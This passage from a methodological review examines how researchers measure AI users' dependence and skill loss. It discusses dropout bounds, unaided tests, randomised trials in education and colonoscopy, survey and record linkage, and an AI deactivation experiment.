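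> best case, if none of the 520 who left are dependent: 48 / 1,000 = 4.8%
>
> worst case, if all of them are: (48 + 520) / 1,000 = 56.8%

The gap between the bounds always equals the share of people who left, here 52 points. With losses like those on OpenRouter, the bounds would be at least 60 points apart. A range this wide has little practical use, but it shows how much a more precise figure would depend on assumptions. If the analyst assumes that people who left are no more likely to be dependent than those who stayed, the upper bound falls to 10%. Many people would find that assumption reasonable, since someone who stops using an assistant has apparently managed without it. The assumption would be wrong if the most dependent users had moved to a rival assistant.

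The most reliable way to narrow the range is to find and test some of the people who left. If the company tests 100 of the 520, chosen at random, and 15 are dependent, the estimate for the whole cohort is 12.6%, with a plausible range of about 10% to 17%. This assumes that all 100 agree to take part. If only 60 do, and 9 of them are dependent, anywhere from none to all of the other 40 could be dependent, so the range for the whole cohort would be about 9% to 30% before allowing for sampling error. Trials that take AI away from people have the same problem when participants drop out.

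## Measuring skill loss with tests taken without AI

Transcripts show only what users did with the AI's help, no matter how long an analyst follows the same people. Finding out what they can do alone requires testing them without the AI.

Suppose a payroll clerk used to ask an assistant why a spreadsheet formula failed, and now pastes in the sheet and asks for one that works. She may have forgotten how formulas work. But she may also be in a hurry at the end of the month, have a newer model that gets the formula right the first time, or have learned from many good answers that she doesn't need to ask why. Haste alone can change requests a good deal. *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (2026), an analysis of 500 student conversations, found that students moved from exploring a subject to extracting answers around assessments. An analyst who compared the start of term with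 exam season would see simpler requests from students who had probably learned more since the term began.

The quality of the finished work isn't good evidence of a person's own skill either. In *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, Fan (2026) points out that usage data record the task, the style of interaction and the output, all of which can improve while the person's own ability stays the same or declines. Fan tried to get around this by using public data that linked 181 university students' chats to their course grades. The students scored far higher on assignments, where they could use AI, than in supervised exams, where they couldn't. But the exams also differed from the assignments in format, timing and stakes, so the gap did not show how AI had affected the students' knowledge.

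Logs are more informative when some of the recorded work is supervised. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) examined an online maths platform that gives both supervised and unsupervised tests. After ChatGPT appeared, students spent less and less time on word problems, which are easy to hand to a chatbot, compared with graph problems, which are not. The difference grew to 11.6% in unsupervised tests but stayed at zero in supervised ones, so the students had not become quicker at maths. Fan reports that retention measured under supervision declined over the same period while unsupervised results rose, so the unsupervised logs alone would have shown only students getting faster and earning better marks.

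### Four explanations for a low score

A poor result on a test without AI can come about in several ways, and each calls for a different comparison.

| What happened | Example | What would identify it |
|---|---|---|
| The person lost a skill | An experienced translator makes mistakes she didn't make two years ago | Her earlier scores, and those of translators who kept working without AI |
| The person never acquired the skill | A trainee finishes every exercise with AI and can't do one alone | Scores of similar beginners who practised without AI |
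| The person gives up sooner | A pupil who can add fractions skips the problem after ten seconds | Whether the score recovers when correct answers earn a reward |
| The sudden withdrawal disrupts the person | A driver gets lost on the first day without satellite navigation but not on the fourth | A second test some days later |

The translator and the trainee both show skill loss under the earlier definition, but the translator may only need a refresher, while the trainee needs the whole course. The pupil and the driver may not have lost any skill.

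### Ten minutes of help with fractions

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three randomised experiments with 1,222 people in the United States. (They are a different team from the Liu and colleagues who planted errors in an assistant's answers.) In the first, participants worked through 12 fraction problems of increasing difficulty. Some had GPT-5 in a sidebar, already supplied with each problem and its solution, so they could get the solution by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems to solve alone. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on their answers. The second experiment repeated the first with improvements, and the third used reading comprehension questions. Each experiment took participants about 15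 minutes or less.

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved alone, AI group | Solved alone, control group | Effect size (*d*) | Skipped, AI group | Skipped, control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | −0.45 | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, repeated | 585 | 71% | 77% | −0.20 | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | −0.42 | 8% | 1% |

Cohen's *d* expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations, a measure of how widely individual scores vary. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. The AI group solved significantly fewer problems in all three experiments. It also skipped more, but in the repeat experiment that difference could be due to chance.

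The repeat experiment gives a better estimate of the effect on fractions. In the first experiment, Liu, Christian and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than 3 of the first 12 problems, to remove people who couldn't do fractions at all. But people in the AI group could ask the AI for the answers, so 97% of them stayed in the analysis, compared with 74% of the control group. The remaining control group was therefore probably better at fractions than the AI group. In the repeat, the researchers based exclusions on a short test that everyone first took without AI, and the effect was less than half as large.

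Probably none of these people lost a skill. Everyone analysed in the repeat had solved at least one fraction problem alone a few minutes earlier, and adults don't forget how to multiply fractions in that time. Reduced effort is a more plausible cause, and the published figures allow a rough check of how much it explains. Liu, Christian and colleagues counted a skipped problem as wrong, so extra skipping lowers the solve rate directly. If everyone who skipped a problem could have solved it, the AI group in the first experiment would have solved 77% and the control group 85%, which cuts the gap from 17 points to 8. The same assumption cuts the gap from 6 points to 3 in the repeat and from 13 to 6 in the reading test. Skipping therefore accounts for at most about half of each gap.

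Reduced effort may explain some of the rest too, since a person can type a careless guess instead of pressing "skip". Missed practice may explain another part. The control group had worked through 11 or 12 fraction problems by hand and seen the correct solution after each mistake, while many in the AI group had just copied answers. Five reading passages provide much less practice, so the gap in the reading test looks more like a result of reduced effort or disruption. The experiments can't separate these causes. Paying for correct answers would have tested the role of effort, and a second test the next day would have shown whether the drop lasted. Liu, Christian and colleagues acknowledge they don't know whether it persists for hours or days, or whether months of daily use would make it larger.

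Other trials have tested people later, with mixed results. Fan describes one by Barcaui, in which 120 students took a surprise test after 45 days. Those who had studied with an unrestricted chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower than those who had studied traditionally. In another, by Contractor and Reyes, access to an assistant raised the unaided scores of 211 students by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later.

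### When people choose how to use the AI

In the repeated fraction experiment, participants in the AI group also said how they had used it:

| Use of AI | People | Solved alone afterwards | Skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly to get answers | 189 | 65% | 13% |
| For hints or clarification | 82 | 76% | 5% |
| Not at all | 37 | 89% | 7% |
| Control group, with no AI on offer | 277 | 77% | 7% |

People chose how to use the AI, so their scores alone can't show that asking for answers is harmful and asking for hints is safe. The 37 people who ignored the AI scored 12 points higher than the control group, although neither group had any help from it. They were probably better at fractions or more motivated to begin with, in ways that three easy questions at the start did not detect. Likewise, people who asked for every answer may have been unusually weak or bored, in which case part of their shortfall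 would have appeared without any AI.

### Programmers learning a new library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) come closest so far to showing how to infer learning from chat patterns. They recruited 52 programmers who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a library (a package of ready-made code) for running several operations at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio as fast as possible. Half, chosen at random, had an assistant built on GPT-4o that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz without AI.

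The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on average (*d* = 0.74) and was not significantly faster. The largest gap was on questions about finding errors in code. That makes sense, because the typical programmer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, while the typical programmer with AI ran into only one. Since nobody knew Trio beforehand, the lower scores reflect a skill not acquired.

Shen and Tamkin then watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the 26 people in the AI group by how they had used it:

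| How they used the AI | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Began with a question or two, then handed over all the code | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
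| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

Some labels used in transcript studies would misclassify these programmers. The lowest scorers sent 5 to 15 messages each, so an analyst who treated long exchanges as a sign of involvement would have rated them highly. Some of them were asking the AI to check their own code, which the Anthropic Economic Index counts as augmentation, its collaborative category. The top scorers began like those who had the AI write everything and differed only in their later questions. Whether people pasted the AI's code or typed it out made no notable difference to their quiz scores. Pasting may help identify people who accept errors, as in the trip-planning experiment, but it doesn't show who learns.

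The scores can't yet be used to interpret transcripts, because only access to the AI was random. The programmers chose how to use it, and what they already knew may have influenced that choice. Of the 26 programmers in the AI group, 8 had not used asyncio, an older library for similar work. A programmer who has used asyncio can ask a precise question about concepts and do the rest alone, while one who is lost will ask for the code. If most of those eight were among the 12 people with low scores, their inexperience could explain much of the difference between the groups that used the AI in different ways. These groups are also tiny, and the 86% average comes from two people.

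In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. After stricter instructions, about 25% still did. Shen and Tamkin solved the problem by moving to another recruitment platform and checking screen recordings. An unsupervised test emailed to users would probably measure how well they do with AI.

### Do chat patterns predict test scores?

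Larger studies have since compared students' chats with their exam results. Yi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning behavior accounts for background-related advantage in AI-assisted education*, taught 318 university students Python or game theory. Two thirds of the students had access to GPT for the lesson and the assignment, and everyone took the exam without it. Students who copied the AI's answers did about as well on the exam as those who never had access to GPT. Students who tried a problem first, checked the AI's answers or corrected its mistakes did better.

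But students from higher-ranked universities, and those with more relevant knowledge, were more likely to use the AI in these active ways. Yi and colleagues see active use as one route by which well-prepared students get more out of AI. It could equally be a result of good preparation, since a student has to know something to notice a mistake. The researchers also classified students partly by what they had tried before opening the chat and how they changed their answers afterwards, which an ordinary transcript doesn't contain. One pattern, correcting the AI's errors, disappeared in the Python course because GPT-4o answered nearly all of the problems correctly. An indicator based on that pattern will stop working as models improve.

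How much someone uses AI is a poor measure of how they use it. In *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026), a study of a course on mathematical proof, students who sent a chatbot more messages tended to score lower on the next exam. Less confident students also sent more messages, even among students with the same earlier exam score. Heavy use may therefore be a sign that a student is struggling, whether or not it affects their learning.

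Abdelghani, Kaiser and Murayama (2026), in *Changes in Help-Seeking Strategies Predict unaided Performance during AI-based Mathematical Learning*, tested the idea most directly. They asked 112 German pupils aged 14 and 15 to prepare for a maths test with a chatbot, and compared the chats with unaided tests taken before and after. For the 89 pupils with enough data, scores on the first test explained about 16% of the variation in scores on the second. The researchers then added four measures of the whole chat: how much the pupil planned and reflected, the share of requests that sought understanding, how long the pupil chatted and how long they spent on the replies. Together these raised the figure to only 18%, an increase that could be due to chance.

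Changes in a pupil's requests from the first half of the chat to the second did help predict the second test score. Suppose a pupil makes four requests in each half. In the first half, three are for an explanation or a method and one is for an answer. In the second, one is for an explanation and three are for answers or confirmation. The balance has moved from +50 points to −50, a change of −100. Most pupils shifted towards requesting answers or confirmation, but those who shifted less, or in the other direction, scored higher on the second test. Including these changes raised the explained variation in scores from 16% to 26%.

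That result should be replicated before other research relies on it. The average pupil sent about eight usable messages, so a single request could change the balance a lot, and the tests had only a few questions. The pupils also chose their own requests, and those who were following the material may have found it easier to keep asking good questions. Still, the failure of the whole-chat measures matters for transcript research because large studies report measures of this kind, such as the share of requests that seek understanding.

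### Trials that assign the form of help

Researchers can avoid the problem of people choosing how they use AI by assigning different kinds of AI help at random. Bastani and colleagues (2025) did this with about a thousand high-school maths students, and Fan summarises their results. One group practised with a plain version of GPT-4. They scored 48% higher in practice than students without AI, but 17% lower in a later exam taken without AI. Another group used the same model with instructions to give hints and withhold solutions. They scored 127% higher in practice, and the exam showed no detectable loss. Since both groups used the same model, the instructions may have made the difference, although the exam may have missed a small loss.

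Whether an AI tutor is guarded or open does not by itself determine whether it harms learning. *How Unrestricted AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning*, from 190researchblog, describes a laboratory trial by Fischer, Rau and Rilke in which 334 university students prepared for an economics exam with a textbook alone or with one of two forms of AI tutor. Unrestricted access improved learning in this trial. The students had a financial incentive to do well in the exam, which may have given them more reason to use the tutor for learning than pupils have with routine practice problems.

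Trials in ordinary teaching have found gains as well. Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a trial of Google's own product with 1,763 junior secondary students in 48 maths classes in Sierra Leone. Teachers in half of the classes used a guided mode of Gemini in half of their weekly lessons for eight weeks, and their students' maths scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations compared with the other classes. Google's *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* adds that students sought conceptual understanding in over 90% of conversations. That doesn't show that such conversations caused the gain, because the trial compared the whole package, including the teachers' part, with normal lessons.

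*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) found a gain in test scores of 0.32 standard deviations, with a plausible range of 0.06 to 0.59. The tests were typically supervised, in-person exams on paper, so students had little chance to use AI. Instructors designed the AI, so the gain may not apply to the general-purpose assistants that most transcript studies cover.

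### Doctors who already had the skill

Nearly all of these people were learning something. To find out whether experienced people lose a skill, researchers have to test professionals. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. AI systems can mark possible growths on the screen. A standard measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

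Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced such a system. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%) in the three months before the introduction, and in 145 of the 648 examinations they performed without AI (22.4%) in the three months after. The fall was 6 percentage points, with a plausible range of 1.6 to 10.5.

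Unlike a quiz score, this measure bears directly on patients' health, and it comes from the doctors' normal work. But the study had no comparison group of doctors who never had the AI, so the fall could reflect a difference in patients, the season or a trend that had already begun. If staff tended to use the AI for patients who seemed more likely to have adenomas, for example, the remaining examinations would find fewer even if every doctor was as skilled as before. The researchers adjusted for several factors and still found a fall, but they could adjust only for what they had recorded.

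A Norwegian trial has since found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. They counted examinations that found at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more:

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
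|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced doctors (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate after removal differed significantly from its rate before. The less experienced doctors' apparent gain disappeared when the analysis accounted for who had performed each examination. The three doctors in that group with the lowest starting rates performed only 56 of its 476 examinations in the last phase. Of the 13 doctors, six got worse, five improved and two stayed the same.

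Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors worked without AI on some days while still using it on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish result may be a temporary effect that fades once the AI is gone, which would make it more like a period of adjustment than a lost skill. The difference could also be due to chance, since the Norwegian data for experienced doctors are compatible with a modest fall, and the Polish data with a fall much smaller than 6 points. The Norwegian measure also leaves out small growths, which may be the first that a less attentive doctor misses.

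The Norwegian trial also had no group without AI, which matters most for the less experienced doctors. Their first and last phases were, on average, about a year and a half apart. If ordinary practice would have improved their skills in that time, an unchanged score would hide a skill loss. Pedersen and colleagues found that time had no effect on detection, which makes this less likely. They also cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which detection without AI did not decline after a system was introduced, and doctors who were already good at detection improved faster. Long studies like this have the same problem, because doctors change for many reasons over three years.

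AI may even help beginners learn the skill. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) looked back at six doctors after their training and found better results among those who had trained with AI. With so few doctors, one talented trainee could account for the difference.

### What an indicator would have to predict

A provider might want to use someone's chats to calculate a score that warns when their own ability is declining. Before anyone uses such a score, it should predict how people do on a supervised test without AI, weeks later, on new problems from the same subject, and it should do so better than an earlier test does. The whole-chat measures in the German study did not predict better than an earlier test. Correct answers on the test should earn a reward, or the score may only identify people who give up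 quickly.

The score should also work for people and AI models that weren't used to build it, and it should agree with experiments. Fan proposes giving students different versions of the same model, such as one that supplies answers, one that gives hints and one that comments on the student's own attempt. If students with hints do better on the later test, the score should have predicted it. It should also pick out the better learners among students who all had hints, because a score that only detects which version a student used adds nothing to the provider's records. Fan expects realistic effects to be 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations, which would take thousands of students to measure.

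Even then, researchers would only have shown that the score predicts learning. To show that it can warn of skill loss in experienced people, they would have to test translators or programmers repeatedly and compare those who use AI with similar colleagues who don't. None of the studies that link chats to test scores has done this.

A score that passed all these tests could still be too weak to use on individuals. Suppose its correlation with later unaided test results was 0.3, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. If both follow the usual bell curve, a person in the lower half on the score would have a 60% chance of being in the lower half on the later unaided test, compared with 50% by chance. That might help a provider compare two versions of a product across a million users, but it would be a poor reason to tell any one user that they are losing their skills. Fan would rule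 out using such classifications for any high-stakes decision about an individual.

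## Linking transcripts to surveys and outside records

A test taken without AI measures a person's skill, but not whether they are lonely, distressed or out of work. Researchers can get this information from a survey, or from records that an employer, school or health service already keeps. To link it to someone's chats, they need either the AI provider's help or a copy of the chats from the user. Researchers lose some people at every step, and those people may be the most important ones to study.

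### A survey inside ChatGPT

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) describes two studies by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. The first linked survey answers to labels for real conversations. OpenAI chose two groups of Advanced Voice Mode users, who can talk to ChatGPT aloud. "Power users" had been among the 1,000 heaviest users of that mode on at least one day, and control users were a random sample. In November 2024, OpenAI showed both groups a pop-up with 11 multiple-choice questions and received 4,076 responses, 1,743 of them from power users.

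A program then ran 25 classifiers on the users' voice conversations to detect signs such as users seeking comfort, or feeling distress when the chatbot was unavailable. It stored only the labels, and nobody read the text. Each user's labels and survey answers carried the same internal user number, so OpenAI could match them.

The matched analysis covered only about 400 people, because it required both a completed survey and more than 80% of conversations in English. Many others never had a chance to answer, since the survey pop-up appeared only on the website and voice mode was at first available only on phones.

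Survey respondents who agreed that ChatGPT was a friend expressed affection and sought support in a larger share of their conversations. This suggests that the conversation labels reflect something users would say about themselves. Respondents also reported whether they would be upset to lose access for a time, which comes close to measuring dependence. But their answers are predictions, and someone who has never lost access may predict badly.

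Emotional use was concentrated in a small minority. Most power users almost never triggered a given classifier, while a few triggered it in over half of their conversations. Over three months, the rate stayed flat or fell for most users but rose for a small group. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether the chatbot or events in these users' lives had caused the rise.

### The four-week trial

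For the second study, the researchers recruited 2,539 people and asked them to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) analyses the 981 who finished, who each received $100 for completing the study.

The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined a mode (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) with a type of topic (personal, non-personal or free choice). A questionnaire measured emotional dependence from 1 to 5, based on distress at being separated from the chatbot and a feeling of needing it. The average after the first week was only 1.45.

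| Assigned version | Average minutes per day | Emotional dependence compared with text, adjusted for time spent (regression coefficient) |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 4.35 | – |
| Neutral voice | 5.56 | −0.07 |
| Engaging voice | 6.16 | −0.11 |

Voice users were less dependent than text users who spent the same amount of time chatting. But adjusting for time loses some of the benefit of random assignment, because the assigned version affected how long people chatted. Someone who spent six minutes a day on text was keener than the average text user, while someone who spent six minutes with the engaging voice was typical. Comparing these two people could make voice look safer than it is. Comparing everyone assigned to voice with everyone assigned to text, regardless of how long they chatted, would avoid this problem.

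Dropout could also have made the groups less comparable, since 61% of recruits did not finish. The nine groups ended up similar in size, averaging 109 people and ranging from 99 to about 120 if they varied evenly around that average, but they could still have contained different kinds of people.

### Why the link with heavy use is a correlation

People who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended the trial more emotionally dependent, with a regression coefficient of 0.10 after adjustment for age, gender and earlier dependence. They were also lonelier and socialised less. The trial does not establish that longer use caused these differences, because the researchers randomised the version and the topic but not the time spent chatting. Beyond the daily minimum, participants decided how long to chat, and their averages ranged from 1 to almost 28 minutes a day.

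Heavy use may have made people dependent, or people who were becoming dependent may have chatted for longer. Something else could also have caused both. For example, a participant whose partner left in the second week might have talked to ChatGPT every evening and reported needing it more at the end of the study.

Adjusting for people's earlier scores doesn't remove this problem, because those scores can't reflect what happened later. The earlier dependence score also wasn't a true starting point, because the researchers first measured dependence after a week of use. If that week had already made someone dependent, the adjustment would hide part of the effect.

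Some evidence suggests that the participants who chatted most were different from the start. Phang and colleagues found that people who socialised less before the trial went on to use ChatGPT slightly more (a correlation of −0.09). Longer use was associated with a decline in socialising (−0.22), but differences in use accounted for only about 5% of the variation in that decline. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a 12-month study suggesting that cause and effect may run both ways, with loneliness leading people to seek companionship from chatbots, which may then make them lonelier.

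The trial also suggests that researchers who look only at emotional conversations may miss dependence. Phang and colleagues found more emotional cues in the chats of people who were lonelier at the start, but did not find this for people with higher early dependence. Fang and colleagues found that the link between time spent and dependence was stronger for people assigned non-personal topics than for those who chose their own topics. Someone who asks for practical advice all day may therefore feel unable to manage without the chatbot, even if their transcripts contain little emotion.

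### What Claude users said about learning and work

Anthropic launched its Economic Index Survey in April 2026, inviting a random sample of Claude users. It then used its privacy-preserving system to link their answers to their sessions from mid-May to early June. After excluding anyone with fewer than five sessions, Anthropic had about 9,700 respondents. About 30% worked in computing or mathematics, compared with 4% of US workers, and 12% were women. The five-session minimum also removed anyone who had recently learned to manage without Claude.

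Sixty-eight percent of respondents said they learned more with AI, and fifty-seven percent said AI had made their skills more valuable. People who handed over whole tasks more often were more likely to say their skills had gained value, and about as likely as everyone else to say they learned more. Anthropic notes that this doesn't fit the common worry that people learn less when they delegate, but also that self-assessments can't rule out skill loss.

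Measurement error could explain some of the flatness in the learning result. Anthropic had at most 20 sessions per person, so it could estimate only roughly how often someone delegated. Someone who delegates in half of their sessions could easily appear to do so in 30% to 70% of a sample of 20 sessions, or 20% to 80% of a sample of five. Errors like these tend to make a real relationship look weaker than it is.

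Ten percent of respondents thought they were likely or very likely to lose their own job within a year. When Anthropic asked these people why, 38% cited AI. Respondents worried more about others, and over a third put the chance that a junior colleague would lose their job above 60%. More than a third expected their own responsibilities to change significantly. Only later employment records could show whether these expectations were right.

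### Can people judge their own skills?

A person can truthfully report learning more with AI and still have lost a skill. Suppose a junior lawyer who used to write contracts from scratch now has Claude draft them and spends the time she saves reading about tax law. She is learning more, but she may be worse at drafting than if she had kept practising, and she would struggle to tell.

The question about the value of skills is an even worse measure of ability. A programmer's skills may be worth more because AI lets her finish more projects, even if she can now write less code without it.

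People may also fail to notice how much the AI contributed. The causal inference specialists seldom noticed an agent's influence on an hour's work, and people are unlikely to find a year of everyday use easier to assess.

Self-report measures distress much better than skill, because people know when they feel anxious without an assistant. The survey would be more useful for measuring skill if researchers also gave a random 500 of the 9,700 respondents a supervised test without AI. If those who say they are learning more also score higher, researchers can use the survey answers to help estimate the skills of the untested respondents, much as they can use machine labels after people have checked a sample of them. If the answers and scores are unrelated, the survey can still show how people feel about their skills.

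### Chats donated through a browser extension

Outside researchers can combine chats and surveys without the provider's help if users hand over their chats. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) did this with Character.AI users in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, which later appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour*. They surveyed 1,131 adults in the United States who had used the app for over a month and talked to at least three of its characters. Participants received $4 for the survey and another $20 if they donated chats. Only 237 did, giving 464,687 messages from 4,664 sessions.

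Donors installed a Chrome extension that exported their chats to a file on their own computer. They could review the file and delete sensitive passages before uploading it to a secure university server. A language model on the researchers' own server then summarised each session, and GPT-4o sorted the summaries by purpose. The deletions protected donors but may have removed some of the best evidence of dependence.

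The three ways of identifying companionship gave very different figures:

| Evidence of companionship | How common it was | Association with well-being (regression coefficient) |
|---|---|---|
| User chose it as their main reason for using chatbots | 11.8% of those surveyed | −0.48 |
| User described the chatbot with words such as "friend" | 51.0% of those surveyed | −0.32 |
| Model found it in the user's chats | 92.9% of donors had at least one such session | −0.27, based on the share of sessions |

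Zhang and colleagues conclude that companionship is more common than users' stated motives suggest. That is plausible, but the 92.9% figure exaggerates the difference because it includes every donor with at least one session labelled as companionship, and the average donor contributed about 20 sessions. If the model mislabelled 5% of ordinary sessions as companionship, about 64% of people with 20 ordinary sessions would be counted by mistake. Romantic role play could also count, even if the user treated it purely as fiction.

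Companionship was associated with lower well-being on all three measures, so the result is unlikely to depend on how people answered one question. The association was stronger among people who used chatbots intensively or confided in them more, but only when Zhang and colleagues identified companionship by users' stated main reason for using chatbots. The donated chats did not confirm this pattern.

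In the survey, more intense use in general went with *higher* well-being. This seems to contradict the ChatGPT trial, but the two studies measured use differently. The trial estimated minutes, while the survey's "intensity" scale also asked whether people were proud of using chatbots and would be sorry to lose them. People happy with their chatbot habit would score highly on such questions. When Zhang and colleagues used the donated chats to measure companionship, intensity no longer went with higher well-being.

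The survey took place at a single point in time, so it can't rule out that unhappy people were more likely to seek companionship. Stanford HAI's headline, *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), suggests an effect that this design can't establish.

Donors also differed from other participants. According to the supplement to *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being*, people were more likely to donate if they were single, confided more in chatbots or had lower well-being. The supplement's table shows that intense users were less likely to donate, but the accompanying text says they were more likely to.

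To correct for these differences, Zhang and colleagues used a *Heckman selection model*, which estimates how likely each person was to donate, then adjusts the association between chats and well-being for how donors were selected. The correction is most reliable when the donation model includes something that affects whether people donate but has no direct connection to their well-being. Every variable used to predict donation, such as age and being single, was also in the model of well-being, so the correction relied heavily on mathematical assumptions about the people who refused.

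### How consent can change the result

Suppose a provider has 1,000 heavy users, of whom 200 are dependent, and 1,000 light users, of whom 50 are. Dependence is then 15 percentage points more common among heavy users. A researcher who can study only those who consent might find something quite different:

| Who consents | Dependent, heavy users | Dependent, light users | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
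| Everyone | 20% | 5% | 15 points |
| 20% of dependent users and 40% of others | 11.1% | 2.6% | 8.5 points |
| 10% of dependent heavy users and 40% of everyone else | 5.9% | 5% | 0.9 points |
| 80% of dependent heavy users and 40% of everyone else | 33.3% | 5% | 28.3 points |

In the second row, dependent users are half as likely to consent as others, and the difference falls by almost half. In the third row, only dependent heavy users are reluctant, perhaps because their chats are the most private. 20 of them take part, along with 320 other heavy users, and the link nearly disappears. The last row shows the opposite bias, which could arise if people who worry about their use are eager to join a study about it.

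Researchers couldn't detect the problem from the overall consent rate. In the third row, 34% of heavy users and 40% of light users take part, which looks like a minor difference. Weighting the sample to restore the right share of heavy users wouldn't correct this, because 5.9% of the heavy users in the sample would still be dependent.

Researchers could test for this bias by randomly offering some people $20 and others $60 to donate their transcripts. If dependence is more common among those who donate for $60, dependent people probably need more persuasion to take part. The random payment would also supply what Zhang and colleagues' Heckman model lacked, a variable that affects who donates but is unrelated to how they felt beforehand. Researchers could also put one question about dependence to people who decline to donate, although some would refuse that too.

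### Matching chats to employment records

Existing records avoid some of these problems because nobody has to fill in a questionnaire. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) combined conversation labels with information about users' education and jobs. Automated classifiers labelled the messages, and the researchers never saw the text. According to Harvard D3, the researchers matched the data in a *data clean room*, where an outside company held the data and ran only queries approved in advance. They received only totals and averages for groups of at least 100 users (United Nations University, *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*).

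The economics blog Sex, Drugs and Economics (2025) quotes some of the results. Work accounted for 37% of messages from users without a bachelor's degree, 46% from those with one and 48% from those with some graduate education. Adjusting for other characteristics roughly halved these differences. Work accounted for 57% of messages from people in computer-related jobs. But Harvard Gazette (2025) reports that recording information and making decisions were among the top uses in nearly every occupation.

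The classifier received no information about a user's education or occupation, according to Forked Lightning, a newsletter by one of the researchers. Such information might have made its labels more accurate, but it could also have created a false link between users' backgrounds and how they use AI. For example, a classifier given users' occupations may label an ambiguous question as work only because the user is a programmer.

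Researchers could adapt this design to test whether students who delegate more do worse in supervised exams:

1. The provider calculates how often each student hands over a whole task, without seeing any exam marks.
2. The provider and the university convert students' email addresses into codes using the same secret method.
3. An outside company matches the codes and removes the records that have no match.
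4. Researchers submit queries that both sides have approved, such as the average mark of students who delegate most.
5. The company releases results only for groups of at least 100 students.

The company has to check combinations of queries as well as group sizes. If 101 students average 60.1 marks and the same group without one student averages 60, anyone can work out that the missing student scored about 70. CDT's *Grounding AI Policy* (2024) suggests that AI companies could share chat data with researchers through clean rooms and *differential privacy*, which adds small random errors to results.

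A minimum group size makes rare problems harder to study. If one student in 200 is dependent, researchers would need about 20,000 matched students to report even one average for the dependent group. They would also be unable to match students who use a private email address for their AI account, and would misjudge those who do most of their work with another AI assistant. Where the law requires consent to use school or health records, refusals would again bias the results.

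Supervised exam marks are the most useful outside record for studying skill loss, provided the university also has marks from before the students started using AI. Health records cover only people who seek help, so they may miss people who confide in a chatbot instead.

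## Experiments that remove or change access to AI

Even if a university matched chats to exam marks and found that students who delegate more do worse, delegation might not be the cause. To find out, researchers have to randomly assign who uses AI or how they use it.

### Two weeks without AI

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 active ChatGPT users in the United States to give up AI assistants for a time between May and July 2026. They randomly assigned 306 to fourteen days without AI and 319 to a single day. Both groups had to install the study's software and give up AI, so the one-day group makes a better comparison than people who did nothing.

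A Chrome extension blocked 36 AI sites. It also checked each person's list of recent ChatGPT conversations, which would reveal use on any device. Participants who followed the rules earned a bonus of $80 in the long group and $5.71 in the short one.

These were mostly practical users. About 84% said they used ChatGPT most often for productivity, and only 3.2% of the conversations collected concerned relationships or personal reflection. The table shows how much more the two-week group changed than the one-day group:

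| Outcome | Difference, in standard deviations | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.10 | Yes |
| Social support | +0.10 | Yes |
| Frequency of meeting people in person | +0.18 | Yes |
| Satisfaction with social life | +0.14 | Narrowly not |
| Emotional state | – | No |
| Time spent working | −0.05 | No |
| Loneliness two weeks after the trial | −0.16 | Yes |

A fall of 0.10 standard deviations is small, and would move a person of average loneliness to about the 46th percentile. The published p-value implies a plausible range of roughly 0.01 to 0.19. The range at follow-up, about 0.03 to 0.30, overlaps with this, so the effect may not have grown after people went back to AI.

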